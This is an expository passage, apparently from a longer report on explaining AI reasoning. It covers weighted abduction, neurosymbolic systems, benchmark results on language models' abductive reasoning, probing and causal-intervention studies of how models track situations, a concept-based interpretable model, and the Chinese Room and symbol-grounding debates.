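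Both methods switch from the sensor to the leak at the same point, and for a related reason. If each cost is the negative logarithm of a probability, adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the explanation with the lowest total cost is the most probable one. The invented costs above don't correspond to these probabilities, but they favor a common cause in the same way.

Probabilities also show how much more likely one explanation is than another. Odds of 6 to 1 in favor of a leak leave about one chance in seven that there is none, which the engineer can weigh against the trouble of taking a pipe joint apart. Invented costs of 12 and 18 cannot be used this way because they do not show how likely a leak is.

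Event frequencies work less well for interpreting texts. Norvig and Wilensky give the example "John was happy. The winning lottery number was 174625." A reader concludes that John has won. A program that uses only event frequencies would assign a very low probability to John holding that number and would search for another explanation for his happiness. The reader relies on knowing that someone chose to put the two sentences together. A gauge reading and a patch of oil have no author, so this objection hardly affects the diagnosis of the compressor, but it would affect a program that read the engineer's log.

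A third proposal, by Hwee Tou Ng and Raymond Mooney, scores an explanation by how many pairs of observations its assumptions connect. The leak scores higher than a sensor fault plus a spill because it accounts for both the reading and the oil. Norvig and Wilensky agree that such coherence matters, but object that this measure favors long chains of assumptions, however improbable, and so also needs some notion of cost or probability.

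### What a single cost leaves out

Norvig and Wilensky's first objection to weighted abduction is that it uses one number to measure two things, the risk of making an assumption and the quality of the explanation it provides. Their example, from Hobbs and colleagues, is the phrase "lube-oil alarm". The original scheme assigns a penalty of 20 for leaving the relation between the two nouns unexplained, but only 5 for each noun. The words are adjacent, so some relation clearly exists, and assuming an unspecified one is very safe. But that assumption explains little, since it doesn't settle whether the alarm sounds when the oil pressure is low or is made out of oil.

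The compressor has the same problem. "Something is wrong with the oil system" is almost certain to be true but nearly useless. "Vibration has loosened the joint behind the cooler" would explain far more but is much more likely to be false. How much risk of error to accept for more detail depends on the purpose. In Norvig and Wilensky's example, someone diagnosing the compressor has to know what a lube-oil alarm does, but someone fetching a box of these alarms from the warehouse does not. This is the third sense of "meaning", what something matters for, and the costs don't include it.

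The program also can't report that it doesn't understand, because some proof always has the lowest cost. In Norvig and Wilensky's version of "The box is in the pen", taking the pen to be a fenced enclosure has a cost of 20.80, less than 10 percent lower than the 23 for failing to understand the word. The problem is worse if the engineer finds that the compressor has lost no oil. That rules out the leak and leaves a sensor fault at 8. Adding a spill to explain the oil adds 10, and so does leaving the oil unexplained. Both total 18, so the costs don't favor explaining the oil over leaving it unexplained.

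Norvig and Wilensky describe a driver who approaches an intersection and hears a traffic officer say "don't - stop", which could mean "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." A careful interpreter would ask for more evidence, but the cost-based program would pick the lower-cost reading, however small the difference. Charniak and Goldman's version would give the driver the probability of each reading but no advice on what to do. Norvig and Wilensky suggest considering the value of each possible outcome along with the probabilities, so that a program could choose an action and direct its search to the questions that matter most.

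Finding the best explanation can also take too long. The number of combinations to consider doubles with each additional possible fault, as it does with each additional input in a Shapley calculation. Clever algorithms can often avoid checking them all, but probably not always. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports a 1990 proof that computing an explanation can be NP-hard even when every rule has the simple form "if these, then that". Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast on all large cases. *Complexity of faceted explanations in propositional abduction*, by Schmidt et al., reports that Tom Bylander and colleagues extended such results in 1991 to finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses, and also found a restricted class of problems that a program can solve efficiently. Settling for a "good enough" explanation doesn't generally help, because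 finding one is NP-hard too. Practical systems therefore use approximations, and may miss the best explanation even when their rules allow it.

The most serious limit in the compressor example is that someone has to write the rules. None of the four rules mentions a failing pump, so if the pump is failing and someone has spilled oil, the program will still report a leak, with a flawless proof. In the survey's terms, the program only selects from candidates already generated by whoever wrote the rules. Adding the pump with a weight of 1.0 would not correct this error, because the leak's total of 12 would still be lower than the total of 20 for a failing pump and a spill. But it would put the right answer on the list, where an engineer who saw the totals for the rejected explanations could find it.

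### Neural perception with explicit rules

Weighted abduction starts from observations that are already in words or logic, such as "low reading", so it can't work directly from a camera's pixels. Hybrid systems, often called *neurosymbolic*, use neural networks to recognize things and explicit rules to draw conclusions about them. Most of those described here don't search for the best-scoring explanation, but they are also meant to show how each conclusion was derived.

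DAIS, a research program funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, produced several such systems. One of them, described in *Reasoning and Learning Services for Coalition Situational Understanding* by Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues, used traffic cameras to detect congestion in two ways. In the first, a neural network classified each camera image directly. In the second, a chain of programs found moving patches in the video, used a neural object detector to discard any that were not vehicles, measured how fast the rest moved, and compared that speed with the road's speed limit and its usual traffic.

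The step-by-step chain can give a reason that a traffic controller could check, such as that the cars are moving far below the road's normal speed. Its object detector remains opaque, so if it mistakes a shadow for a car, the explanation will mention a car. The direct classifier was more accurate. Of the images it marked as congested, 98 percent were, and it caught 96 percent of all congestion. For the step-by-step chain, the corresponding figures were 79 and 87 percent.

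Harborne and colleagues used the more transparent chain to help explain the classifier when the two agreed. This is risky because two systems can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so an account that is faithful to the chain would be only plausible for the classifier. Their other method tests the classifier itself by running the object detector on the regions of the image that most influenced the verdict. If the detector finds no cars there, the system refers the case to a person. This check could catch a classifier that had learned to recognize wet roads, for example, as long as no cars were in the same part of the image.

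A later DAIS platform applied a similar division to events in a city. In *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020) used neural networks to detect simple events, each from a single sensor, such as a shooting on camera. A reasoner then combined these into complex events using the event calculus, a logic for describing what happens and when, and probabilities to account for uncertain detections. To explain the detection of the shooting, the platform highlighted the gunman in the video and not the passerby, and showed that the pictures had influenced the detection more than the sound. For a complex event, it could show which simple events the reasoner had combined and how.

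The highlighting is a form of attribution, so it marks the gunman without showing what about him the network responded to. The reasoner's account is more complete, but it takes "shooting detected" as given. Barrett-Powell and colleagues had not yet tested whether such layered explanations help people. According to *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning* (Preece, Braines and colleagues, 2021), one motive for the design was a shortage of data. The situations that matter most usually provide too few examples to train a neural network.

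In *Explaining Explaining*, a 2024 conference paper, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues separate the two parts according to what users want explained. In their simulation, a man named Danny asks a ground robot and a drone to find keys he has lost in his apartment. The ground robot translates the request into a formal language with one unambiguous symbol for each concept, then retrieves a plan for finding lost objects. The plan requires knowing what the object is, what it looks like, and where its owner last saw it. The robot has only the first piece of information, so it asks Danny for the other two. It translates its sensor data into the same formal language.

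Panels on the screen show these translations, the robot's agenda, and its reasoning in English, so a user can see what the robot took the request to mean and why it asked its questions. The panels don't cover the parts that use machine learning, such as how the robots move and search a space. Nirenburg and colleagues consider this acceptable, since hardly anyone needs to know how a robot keeps its balance. They keep language models out of any step that requires an explanation because they believe generative AI is unexplainable and will remain so. Their paper shows what such an explanation looks like, but it demonstrates only one search and doesn't measure how often the robots misinterpret a request, so it doesn't establish how far the method extends beyond one apartment.

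Newer hybrids combine neural networks and rules more closely, which can make it harder to tell which produced the answer. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) classifies images with an off-the-shelf vision-language model and, separately, with logical rules about visual concepts in the image. Its final answer is a weighted sum of the two scores. If the weight on the rules is small, the system may present a readable rule that had little effect on the answer. A faithful account would have to include the weight and both scores.

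Other systems reduce the work of writing rules. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a logic program assembles candidate rules from facts, and a model that handles both images and text puts the rules into plain language. The system keeps the rule that best fits the positive examples and least fits the negative ones. In some tests, the same model scores how well the rules fit, so anyone can read the chosen rule, but part of the reason it was chosen is inside the neural network.

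Abduction can also train the perceiving network. In the NeuroLog framework, which *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) adapts, the rules are fixed and the trainers know only the right final answer for each example. The system works backward from that answer to every combination of facts that would have produced it, and uses the network's activations to weight the facts in each combination. Applied to the compressor, a training example labeled "leak" would train the camera network to detect oil without anyone marking the oil in the picture. This saves labeling work, but the network may learn a misleading cue, which is known as the Clever Hans effect. If wet decks happened to accompany leaks in the training examples, the network's "oil" signal could come to mean a wet deck, and every proof that used the signal would still look sound.

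### How well language models abduce

Language models don't need a hand-written list of candidate explanations. When asked why a compressor has low oil pressure, a model can draw on its training data to list a failing pump, a clogged filter or the wrong grade of oil. This removes the most restrictive limit of weighted abduction, but it also removes the explicit scores that let people inspect how a candidate was chosen.

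*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do both parts of the job. It brought 27 existing datasets into one format, including everyday stories, medical cases and computer system failures. The model gets all the evidence at once in 21 datasets, has to ask questions or run tests in five, and receives evidence in installments it can't control in one. The paper reports results for eight language models on 50 cases from each dataset. The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families, and most were small or mid-sized, so the results don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

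Models were much better at recognizing a good explanation than at producing one. On a dataset called ART, which gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks what happened in between, average accuracy was 84.5 percent when models chose between supplied explanations and 38.2 percent when they wrote their own. The difference in ability is smaller than these figures suggest, because guessing between two options is right half the time. In addition, another language model graded the written explanations against a reference answer and may have rejected good ones that differed from it. The researchers checked samples of its grading but did not measure its accuracy systematically.

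When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they did better on some tasks and worse on others. On a set of logic problems, it raised one small Qwen model's score from 13.3 to 68.0 percent. On a task that required the model to come up with its own hypothesis, it lowered a small Gemma model's score from 40.0 to 2.7 percent. Within datasets, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

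AbductionBench also included Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and probabilities but no text. On six sets of single-choice questions it averaged 62.0 percent, more than any of the four small language models did when answering directly. It nearly matched the best models on short everyday cases. On long detective stories, where the solution depends on many clues, it scored 36.0 percent, against 73.3 percent for the best model. A system can therefore pick the better of two short explanations without giving a reason, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can explain its choice.

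When models had to gather the evidence themselves, their questions got worse as the conversation went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant questions and tests fell from 52 to 25 percent. Part of the decline may be because hard cases last longer and make up more of the later turns. The hardest of these tasks was finding the cause of a failure in a cloud computing system. The best model named both the type of fault and the faulty component in 10 percent of cases, and four of the eight models never did.

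The clearest test of interpretation supplies evidence in stages, which shows whether a model revises its answer. In each case, the model had to name the group responsible for a cyberattack. It received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, such as the group's motives, techniques and earlier incidents, and gave its best answer after each turn. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. The published accuracies imply that about 326 runs began with the wrong group and only seven of those ended with the right one, while two other runs went from right to wrong. The smallest model changed its answer in nearly half its runs and never reached the right one.

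The program with four rules did better at this than most of the models. It recalculated all the totals after every new observation, so it dropped the sensor fault as soon as the oil was added to the evidence. A language model receives its earlier answers along with the new evidence, which may make it more likely to repeat them. The models may also have failed to revise because they had too little knowledge of the right group to recognize it from ten more clues, or because the researchers had turned off their built-in reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum. Each case was run only once. The result shows that these models, used in this way, seldom recover from a bad start. Determining whether they repeat earlier answers despite the evidence or lack the necessary knowledge would require a test in which the model has demonstrated knowledge of the right group.

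The researchers also compared the written reasoning behind right and wrong answers on tasks that supplied all the evidence at once. The reasoning behind right answers mentioned more of the evidence (72 percent versus 61 percent) and compared the candidates somewhat more thoroughly. The earliest sign of a wrong answer was a contradiction that the model left unresolved, often before it settled on a hypothesis. Both kinds of reasoning moved from evidence to hypothesis in much the same way, so a reader could not have told them apart by their form. The researchers treat this reasoning as model output and do not claim that it is faithful.

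AbductionBench compares answers with a reference answer, which can't show how close a wrong explanation came to being the best one. *ABD* (2026) provides a stricter test, in artificial worlds described entirely in logic. A model proposes a rule for when something counts as an exception, and a solver checks whether the rule accounts for all the observations and how many exceptions it needs. The solver also computes a lower bound on that number. The gap between the two numbers measures how wasteful the model's explanation is. In exchange for this precision, the test uses tiny worlds and doesn't require the model to decide what counts as evidence.

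### Keeping the hypotheses outside the model

If language models are good at suggesting explanations and poor at revising them, a separate program could keep track of the candidates. In *Graph of States* (2026), a symbolic layer records hypotheses and findings in a graph of causes and effects. It picks the hypothesis to investigate next and sends language-model agents to gather evidence. Depending on what they find, it either pursues that hypothesis in more detail or backtracks to an earlier one. The program records each change of hypothesis, so an engineer can see which finding caused it.

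*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and addresses two old complaints about weighted abduction. Neural networks propose the hypotheses and estimate the numbers, so nobody has to set each one by hand. Fixed rules, which people choose and can inspect, determine when the evidence is strong enough to accept a conclusion. A ship's owners, for example, could require stronger evidence to rule out a leak than to report one. A program with such a rule could also withhold judgment, as Norvig and Wilensky's driver needed to do at the intersection.

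The numbers themselves are harder to defend. In the paper's implementation, a neural network turns each hypothesis into a list of numbers, and the system estimates how two hypotheses bear on each other from how close their lists are. Sentences about the same subject tend to get similar lists even when they contradict each other, as "the joint is leaking" and "the joint is not leaking" do. An engineer could follow every later step, from the estimate to the decision to commit, but still couldn't see why the network had produced that estimate.

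## How language models represent the situation they read about

In weighted abduction, each hypothesis is a line in a table, so anyone can see that a leak is one of the hypotheses. A language model has no such table, so if it reads the engineer's log and reports a leak, any representation of the compressor must be in its activations. Only experiments can show whether a language model meets the first condition for an adequate account, that some internal state stands for the situation.

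Psychologists call a human reader's internal representation of the things, states and relations in a text a *situation model*. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "the fish ate the worm". A reader gathers that the fish was probably hungry and that the worm is dead, although the sentence mentions neither. Similarly, someone who reads "closed the drain valve" in the engineer's log should still know ten entries later that the valve is closed.

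### Reading a fact from an activation

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's activations. To find out whether a model that has read the log carries the information that the drain valve is open, researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Write several thousand logs, some of which leave the valve open and some closed.
2. Run the model on each log and save its activation at a chosen token and layer.
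3. Train the probe to predict "open" or "closed" from the saved activations, without changing the model.
4. Test the probe on new logs.

Most probes are linear. If **h** is the activation, the probe computes

*p*(open) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **w** is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

A probe's high score may have little to do with the language model. If the valve ends up closed in 80 percent of the logs, a probe that always predicts "closed" is right 80 percent of the time. A large enough probe can also learn the task itself, working out the valve's final position from activations that only record the words "opened" and "closed". Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with controls. They may train the same probe on activations from a network with random weights, or on the lists of numbers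 that stand for the words before the first layer has processed them. If the probe does equally well there, the trained model's processing did not improve the score.

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present in the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model may contain information it never uses. Similarly, the program that shut the compressor down because of the pressure had computed a number for a leak but did not use it in that decision.

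### Changing a state to see what it does

A probe can show that a model's internal state carries information about a situation, but not that this information affects the model's output. A *causal intervention* tests for that effect by changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, researchers could save the activations from a run on a log in which someone opened a valve, then copy them into a run on a log in which the valve stayed closed. If the model then answers "open" when asked about the valve, the copied activations affect its answer.

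Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what each kind of evidence supports. In their example, a model refuses harmful requests. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't establish that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new prompts. The third and hardest kind of claim is about what the model would have done with a particular prompt if one state had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Explaining why a model reported a leak tonight requires a claim of this kind.

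### The first evidence, from 2021 and 2023

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used both methods on BART and T5, two early language models that had learned only from text. One set of texts described beakers of colored liquid, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from a text-based game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers trained the models further on these texts, then used linear probes to read the final state of each object, mostly from the words that named it. Their results for T5 and the controls, in percent, were:

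| | Beakers: single objects | Beakers: whole situation | Game: single objects | Game: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probe beat every control, so T5 had computed something about the objects' final states. But for single beakers the probe beat the random network by only about 11 points, and it recovered the whole set of beakers in one case out of seven.

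In the intervention, Li and colleagues started with two texts about the same beakers, one that ended by draining the first beaker and one that ended by draining the second. They took the activations for the first text and replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the ones from the second text. The result corresponded to a situation that neither text described, with both beakers empty. T5 then had to write the next instruction, which made sense only if it didn't pour from an empty beaker. After the swap, 75.4 percent of its instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts. So the activations that recorded the beakers' contents also influenced what T5 wrote next. The experiment did not show whether T5's mistakes came from errors in these activations or from the way it used them.

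Yamakoshi and colleagues looked for a situation model with a harder test, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If the last word is "available", "he" is George. Grammar doesn't settle this, so a reader has to know how telephone calls work. The researchers assembled 200 such pairs and tested ALBERT, a model that fills in missing words. A pair counted as correct only if the pronoun was matched to the right person in both sentences, so a model that ignored the last word would have scored zero. ALBERT scored 31.5 percent, and people scored 94.1 percent.

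For pairs that ALBERT got right, the researchers ran both sentences and swapped their activations at one token and layer. They measured the effect as an odds ratio. If ALBERT gave Paul four times the probability of George before the swap and half the probability of George afterward, the odds ratio would be 4 / 0.5 = 8. In the early layers, only swaps at the last word had much effect. In later layers, swaps elsewhere began to have an effect, including at the comma in the middle of the sentence, and then at the two names. The researchers also intervened on ALBERT's 64 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another, and found significant effects for 23.

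Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. When both versions ended in words with the same meaning, such as "accessible" and "available", swapping had no significant effect. When grammar alone identified the person, as in "they weren't" versus "he wasn't", the information took a more direct route from the verb to the pronoun. Yamakoshi and colleagues still doubted that they had found a genuine situation model. ALBERT might instead have learned that certain words go together, although a further analysis made this unlikely. They also observed that any situation model has to be "lazy". A reader, human or machine, works out only what the task requires, because nobody can list everything that follows from an event such as a telephone call.

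### Tracking changes to a situation

Laziness matters more when the situation keeps changing. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts about seven numbered boxes. For example, a peach might start in Box 1, a jar in Box 2 and an apple in Box 0. Then a watch is added to Box 1, the jar is removed from Box 2 and the apple is moved to Box 1. The text ended with "Box 1 contains the", and the model had to continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

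A model could keep track of what is in every box as it reads, or it could collect the information about one box only after the question names it. To distinguish these possibilities, Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the activation at the final "the". They trained *global* probes to predict which box, if any, each object was in, and *local* probes to predict only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

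In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes were less than 30 percent accurate on objects that the text mentioned, where chance was about 12 percent. The local probes were nearly 90 percent accurate, where chance was about 50 percent. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, showed the same pattern. A third set of probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the activation contained information about the other boxes' objects, but not about where they were.

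The local state wasn't precise either. When CodeLlama's local probes predicted that an object was in the box, they were right 57 percent of the time, and they missed more than a third of the objects that were there. When probes on the box numbers in earlier sentences made such predictions, they were right only 13 percent of the time. This suggests that CodeLlama had not stored each box's contents as it read.

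Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel, at the last token. If a model instead worked through the changes in order across successive layers once it reached the question, probes would find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The researchers found no such sequence, even in cases that the model answered correctly.

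The researchers also found out how the models handle removal, and their experiment shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. In the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could read that an object had been removed from a box both at "jar" and at the box number. The researchers then erased the information that the probes relied on. Erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back into CodeLlama's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model was using a mark on the jar that meant "removed", regardless of the box.

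In ordinary tests this shortcut works, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted where it would fail. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly removed it from Box 3 in 84 percent of cases, and Llama in 49 percent. When two boxes each held a pill and one pill was removed, CodeLlama also lost the other in 56 percent of cases, and Llama in 27 percent. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in roughly 60 to 75 percent of these failures. When an object was removed and later put back, CodeLlama failed 62 percent of the time but Llama only 1 percent, so Llama, the larger model, wasn't relying on the mark alone.

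After reading in a maintenance log that someone removed the gasket from one pump, a similar model might omit the gasket from another. An examination of the internal states revealed this, but ordinary test questions would not have.

These findings come from models released in 2023 and 2024, tested in a setting where they performed poorly. When the models only had to complete the text, as in the probe experiments, CodeLlama named the exact contents of the box in fewer than a third of cases, regardless of how many times the text changed them. Llama was correct in 26 to 56 percent of cases. With two worked examples, Llama reached 91 percent when the contents had changed once, but the probes were not trained under those conditions. Linear probes can also miss information stored in a more complicated form. A stronger model might keep a running record that these experiments would not have found.

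### Reconstructing whole stories

Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, seems at first to have found one. Liu used simple stories in which four people walk between six rooms, picking up and dropping three objects. If Mary picks up the football and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the story never states this. Liu tried to recover every object's location after each sentence from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at that sentence's final punctuation mark.

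A standard probe reads a single activation, but Liu's main system, called a decoder, also combines readings across sentences. It first determines where each person is and who holds each object. Then it applies a fixed rule:

- If someone holds the object, the object is where that person is.
- If nobody holds it, the object is where it was after the previous sentence.

To find people and holders, the decoder chooses the sequence of states *y* with the highest total score. Apart from a score for the starting state, the total is

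Σ *u*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ [ *A*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + *B*ₜ(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) ]

Here *u*ₜ scores each possible state after sentence *t*, *A* captures the general tendency of things to stay as they are, and *B*ₜ captures whether this particular sentence signals a change. Both *u*ₜ and *B*ₜ come from the activation for sentence *t* alone. Removing terms from the formula shows what each contributes:

| Terms in the decoder | Object locations correct | Whole stories correct |
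|---|---|---|
| *u* only: each activation by itself | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| *u* and *A* | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| *u*, *A* and *B* | 98.1% | 82.8% |

With only *u*, a single activation, the decoder identified who held an object 75 percent of the time and where a person was 51 percent of the time. The activation therefore contained some information about the current situation in a form that a small network could read, but far from all of it. The decoder had to combine sentences to get the rest, and its accuracy was 97.3 percent even when it could use only the sentences up to that point.

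The 98.1 percent score is no evidence that Qwen tracked the story, because the decoder could do the tracking itself as long as each sentence described what had just happened. Liu gave the same decoder only the input numbers for the words of each sentence, before any layer of Qwen had processed them, and it scored 98.5 percent. Qwen may or may not have maintained the situation internally.

### An interpretation assembled on demand

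Li and colleagues' results don't conflict with those from 2026, since neither set shows a running record. Li and colleagues found each beaker's state mainly in the activations at the words for that beaker. BART and T5 take in the whole input before they write anything, so the activation at a beaker's first description can already reflect what happens to the beaker later. CodeLlama and Llama read from left to right, so their activations for early words can't reflect later events or the question, which comes last.

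If a language model assembles its situation model only when asked a question, it may have no earlier interpretation to report. Suppose it reads a night's log and the engineer then asks whether the compressor is leaking. The model collects the entries that bear on a leak and answers yes. The explanation "I concluded there was a leak when I read about the oil on the deck" would be plausible but unfaithful, because the model had not reached a conclusion before the engineer asked. A faithful explanation would have to include the question, since it determined which entries the model collected.

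A different question could produce a different situation model. If the same language model were asked whether the pump is failing, it might use other entries and answer yes again, without comparing the two answers. The engineer might not discover the inconsistency by reading the language model's activations during the night, or by translating them into sentences, because it would not have reached either conclusion yet.

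The first condition for an adequate account can still be met. The local probes found a state for the box in question, and an explanation could report that state even if it exists only while the model is answering. But there would be no single representation of the whole compressor behind all the answers.

It is uncertain how widely this applies. Tang and colleagues suspect that their task encouraged the shortcut, because every object that can appear in the answer is mentioned in the text. They cite earlier work in which small models trained on artificial tasks did process changes step by step, and a model trained on the board game Othello represented the state of the board. Diagnosing a compressor differs from listing a box's contents, because the answer may be a fault that isn't mentioned in the log. None of these experiments tested whether a model forms such a diagnosis before anyone asks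 for it.

### Building readable concepts in from the start

Developers can train a model to have readable states instead of searching for them in a finished model. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did this by changing the usual training in several ways for Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

First, they labeled the training text. An automated system divided more than a trillion tokens into short passages and marked which of about 33,000 concepts each passage contained. The concepts ranged from broad subjects to matters of tone. Next, they inserted a *concept module* between the last layer and the output. It splits each final activation into three parts:

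**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

The first part, **k**, is a weighted sum of the labeled concepts. The second, **u**, is a weighted sum of unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own. The remainder, **ε**, is what the concepts don't capture. Additional objectives train the model to detect the labeled concepts and to keep the unlabeled ones distinct from them.

Because the output step is linear, the score for each possible next word is the sum of the contributions from these parts. Suppose the score for "leak" is 6.0, with 2.5 from the concept "lubrication", 1.5 from "pipe fittings", 1.2 from unlabeled concepts and 0.8 from the remainder. Setting "lubrication" to zero in the module would lower the score by exactly 2.5. This effect is certain because Steerling's concepts are part of the calculation, whereas a probe reads a state that the model may not use.

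Steerling also learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. This gives it a trained representation of a missing word, which attribution can use to stand for "no evidence" instead of an arbitrary substitute.

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training ensures that it meets five requirements. The reported variables must take part in the calculation, and their scores must predict the effect of editing them. Those edits must resemble conditions in the model's training. The labels must describe the variables accurately, and the concepts must account for at least a stated share of the output, with the remainder reported. They describe this as a guarantee for particular questions about the model, not a claim that people can understand every part of it.

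The design guarantees the exact sum, but the quality of the labels and the share of the output that the concepts explain have to be measured. On average, concepts accounted for 87.6 percent of the output scores. That figure includes unlabeled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output a person could understand from the labels. To check the labels, another language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept most strongly promoted, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. A label can also be incomplete. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make the label misleading even if the score was exact.

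Editing concepts proved harder than reading them. In an early version of the model, many of the less common concepts never became active when the researchers added them to the activations, however strong the edit. Training had not included such edits, so the researchers added some to a later stage of training. This and other changes raised the average score for how clearly the intended concept appeared in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

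The concept module's effect on performance is hard to isolate. Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, while six openly available models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the difference can't be attributed to the module alone. In a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. They kept the remainder **ε** because removing it, to force every prediction through the concepts, reduced performance too much.

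Steerling's concepts describe what a passage is about, but a situation model would contain more. "The joint is leaking" and "the joint is not leaking" could receive the same labels, and a list of active concepts doesn't record which box holds the apple. The layers below the concept module also remain opaque. An engineer could learn exactly how much "lubrication" contributed to the word "leak" and get a score for each word of the log, but would not see the model's steps from oil on the deck to "lubrication".

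## Whether a machine's internal states mean anything

An activation is a list of numbers, and when a probe reads "valve open" from it, the researchers supply those words. Several philosophers have argued that nothing inside a computer means anything except to the people who interpret it. If they are right, a machine can't explain what a situation means to it, because situations don't mean anything to it.

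### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of this objection in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a restaurant burns a man's hamburger to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader knows that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this is never stated, and the programs could also answer questions that required this kind of inference. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

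Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he sends out "answers". Eventually nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he understands nothing of the story, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks.

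The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the general argument as Searle gave it in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by shape.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations are not enough to produce contents.

It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The Chinese Room supports the third premise.

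According to the *systems reply*, Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the room, and the whole system of person, rules and notes may understand it. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block respond that there might then be two minds in one head, and the other one might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't. Searle objects that his critics simply assume that something in the system understands. He has a point, but his example doesn't show that nothing in the system does.

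Other critics accept that a program on paper is purely formal but deny the first premise for a running computer, because a computer is a physical machine whose states have causes and effects. David Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

If meaning depends on causes, connecting the computer to the world might give its states meaning. Searle considers a robot with a camera and replies that some of the symbols entering the room would now come from the camera, but he would still see only symbols. On his view, wiring a monitoring program to the compressor's gauge would make no difference either. But on the causal theories of meaning that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a state can be about the oil pressure even if nothing in the system is aware that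 it is. The disagreement is therefore about whether meaning requires awareness. Searle ties genuine meaning to states that are at least potentially conscious. The four conditions for an adequate account don't require consciousness, but they do require a state that stands for the situation.

### Learning from form alone

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown symbols. He asked how symbols could have their own meaning rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024). This is the *symbol grounding problem*, where *grounding* is whatever connects an internal symbol or state to the thing in the world it is about. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, including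 detectors for the features that members of a category share.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation *M* between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. It consists of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression such as "Open the window!" and *i* is an intent that it can convey. Understanding is working out *i* from *e*. Their argument has these premises:

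1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model that learns only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone contains too little information to recover the relation.

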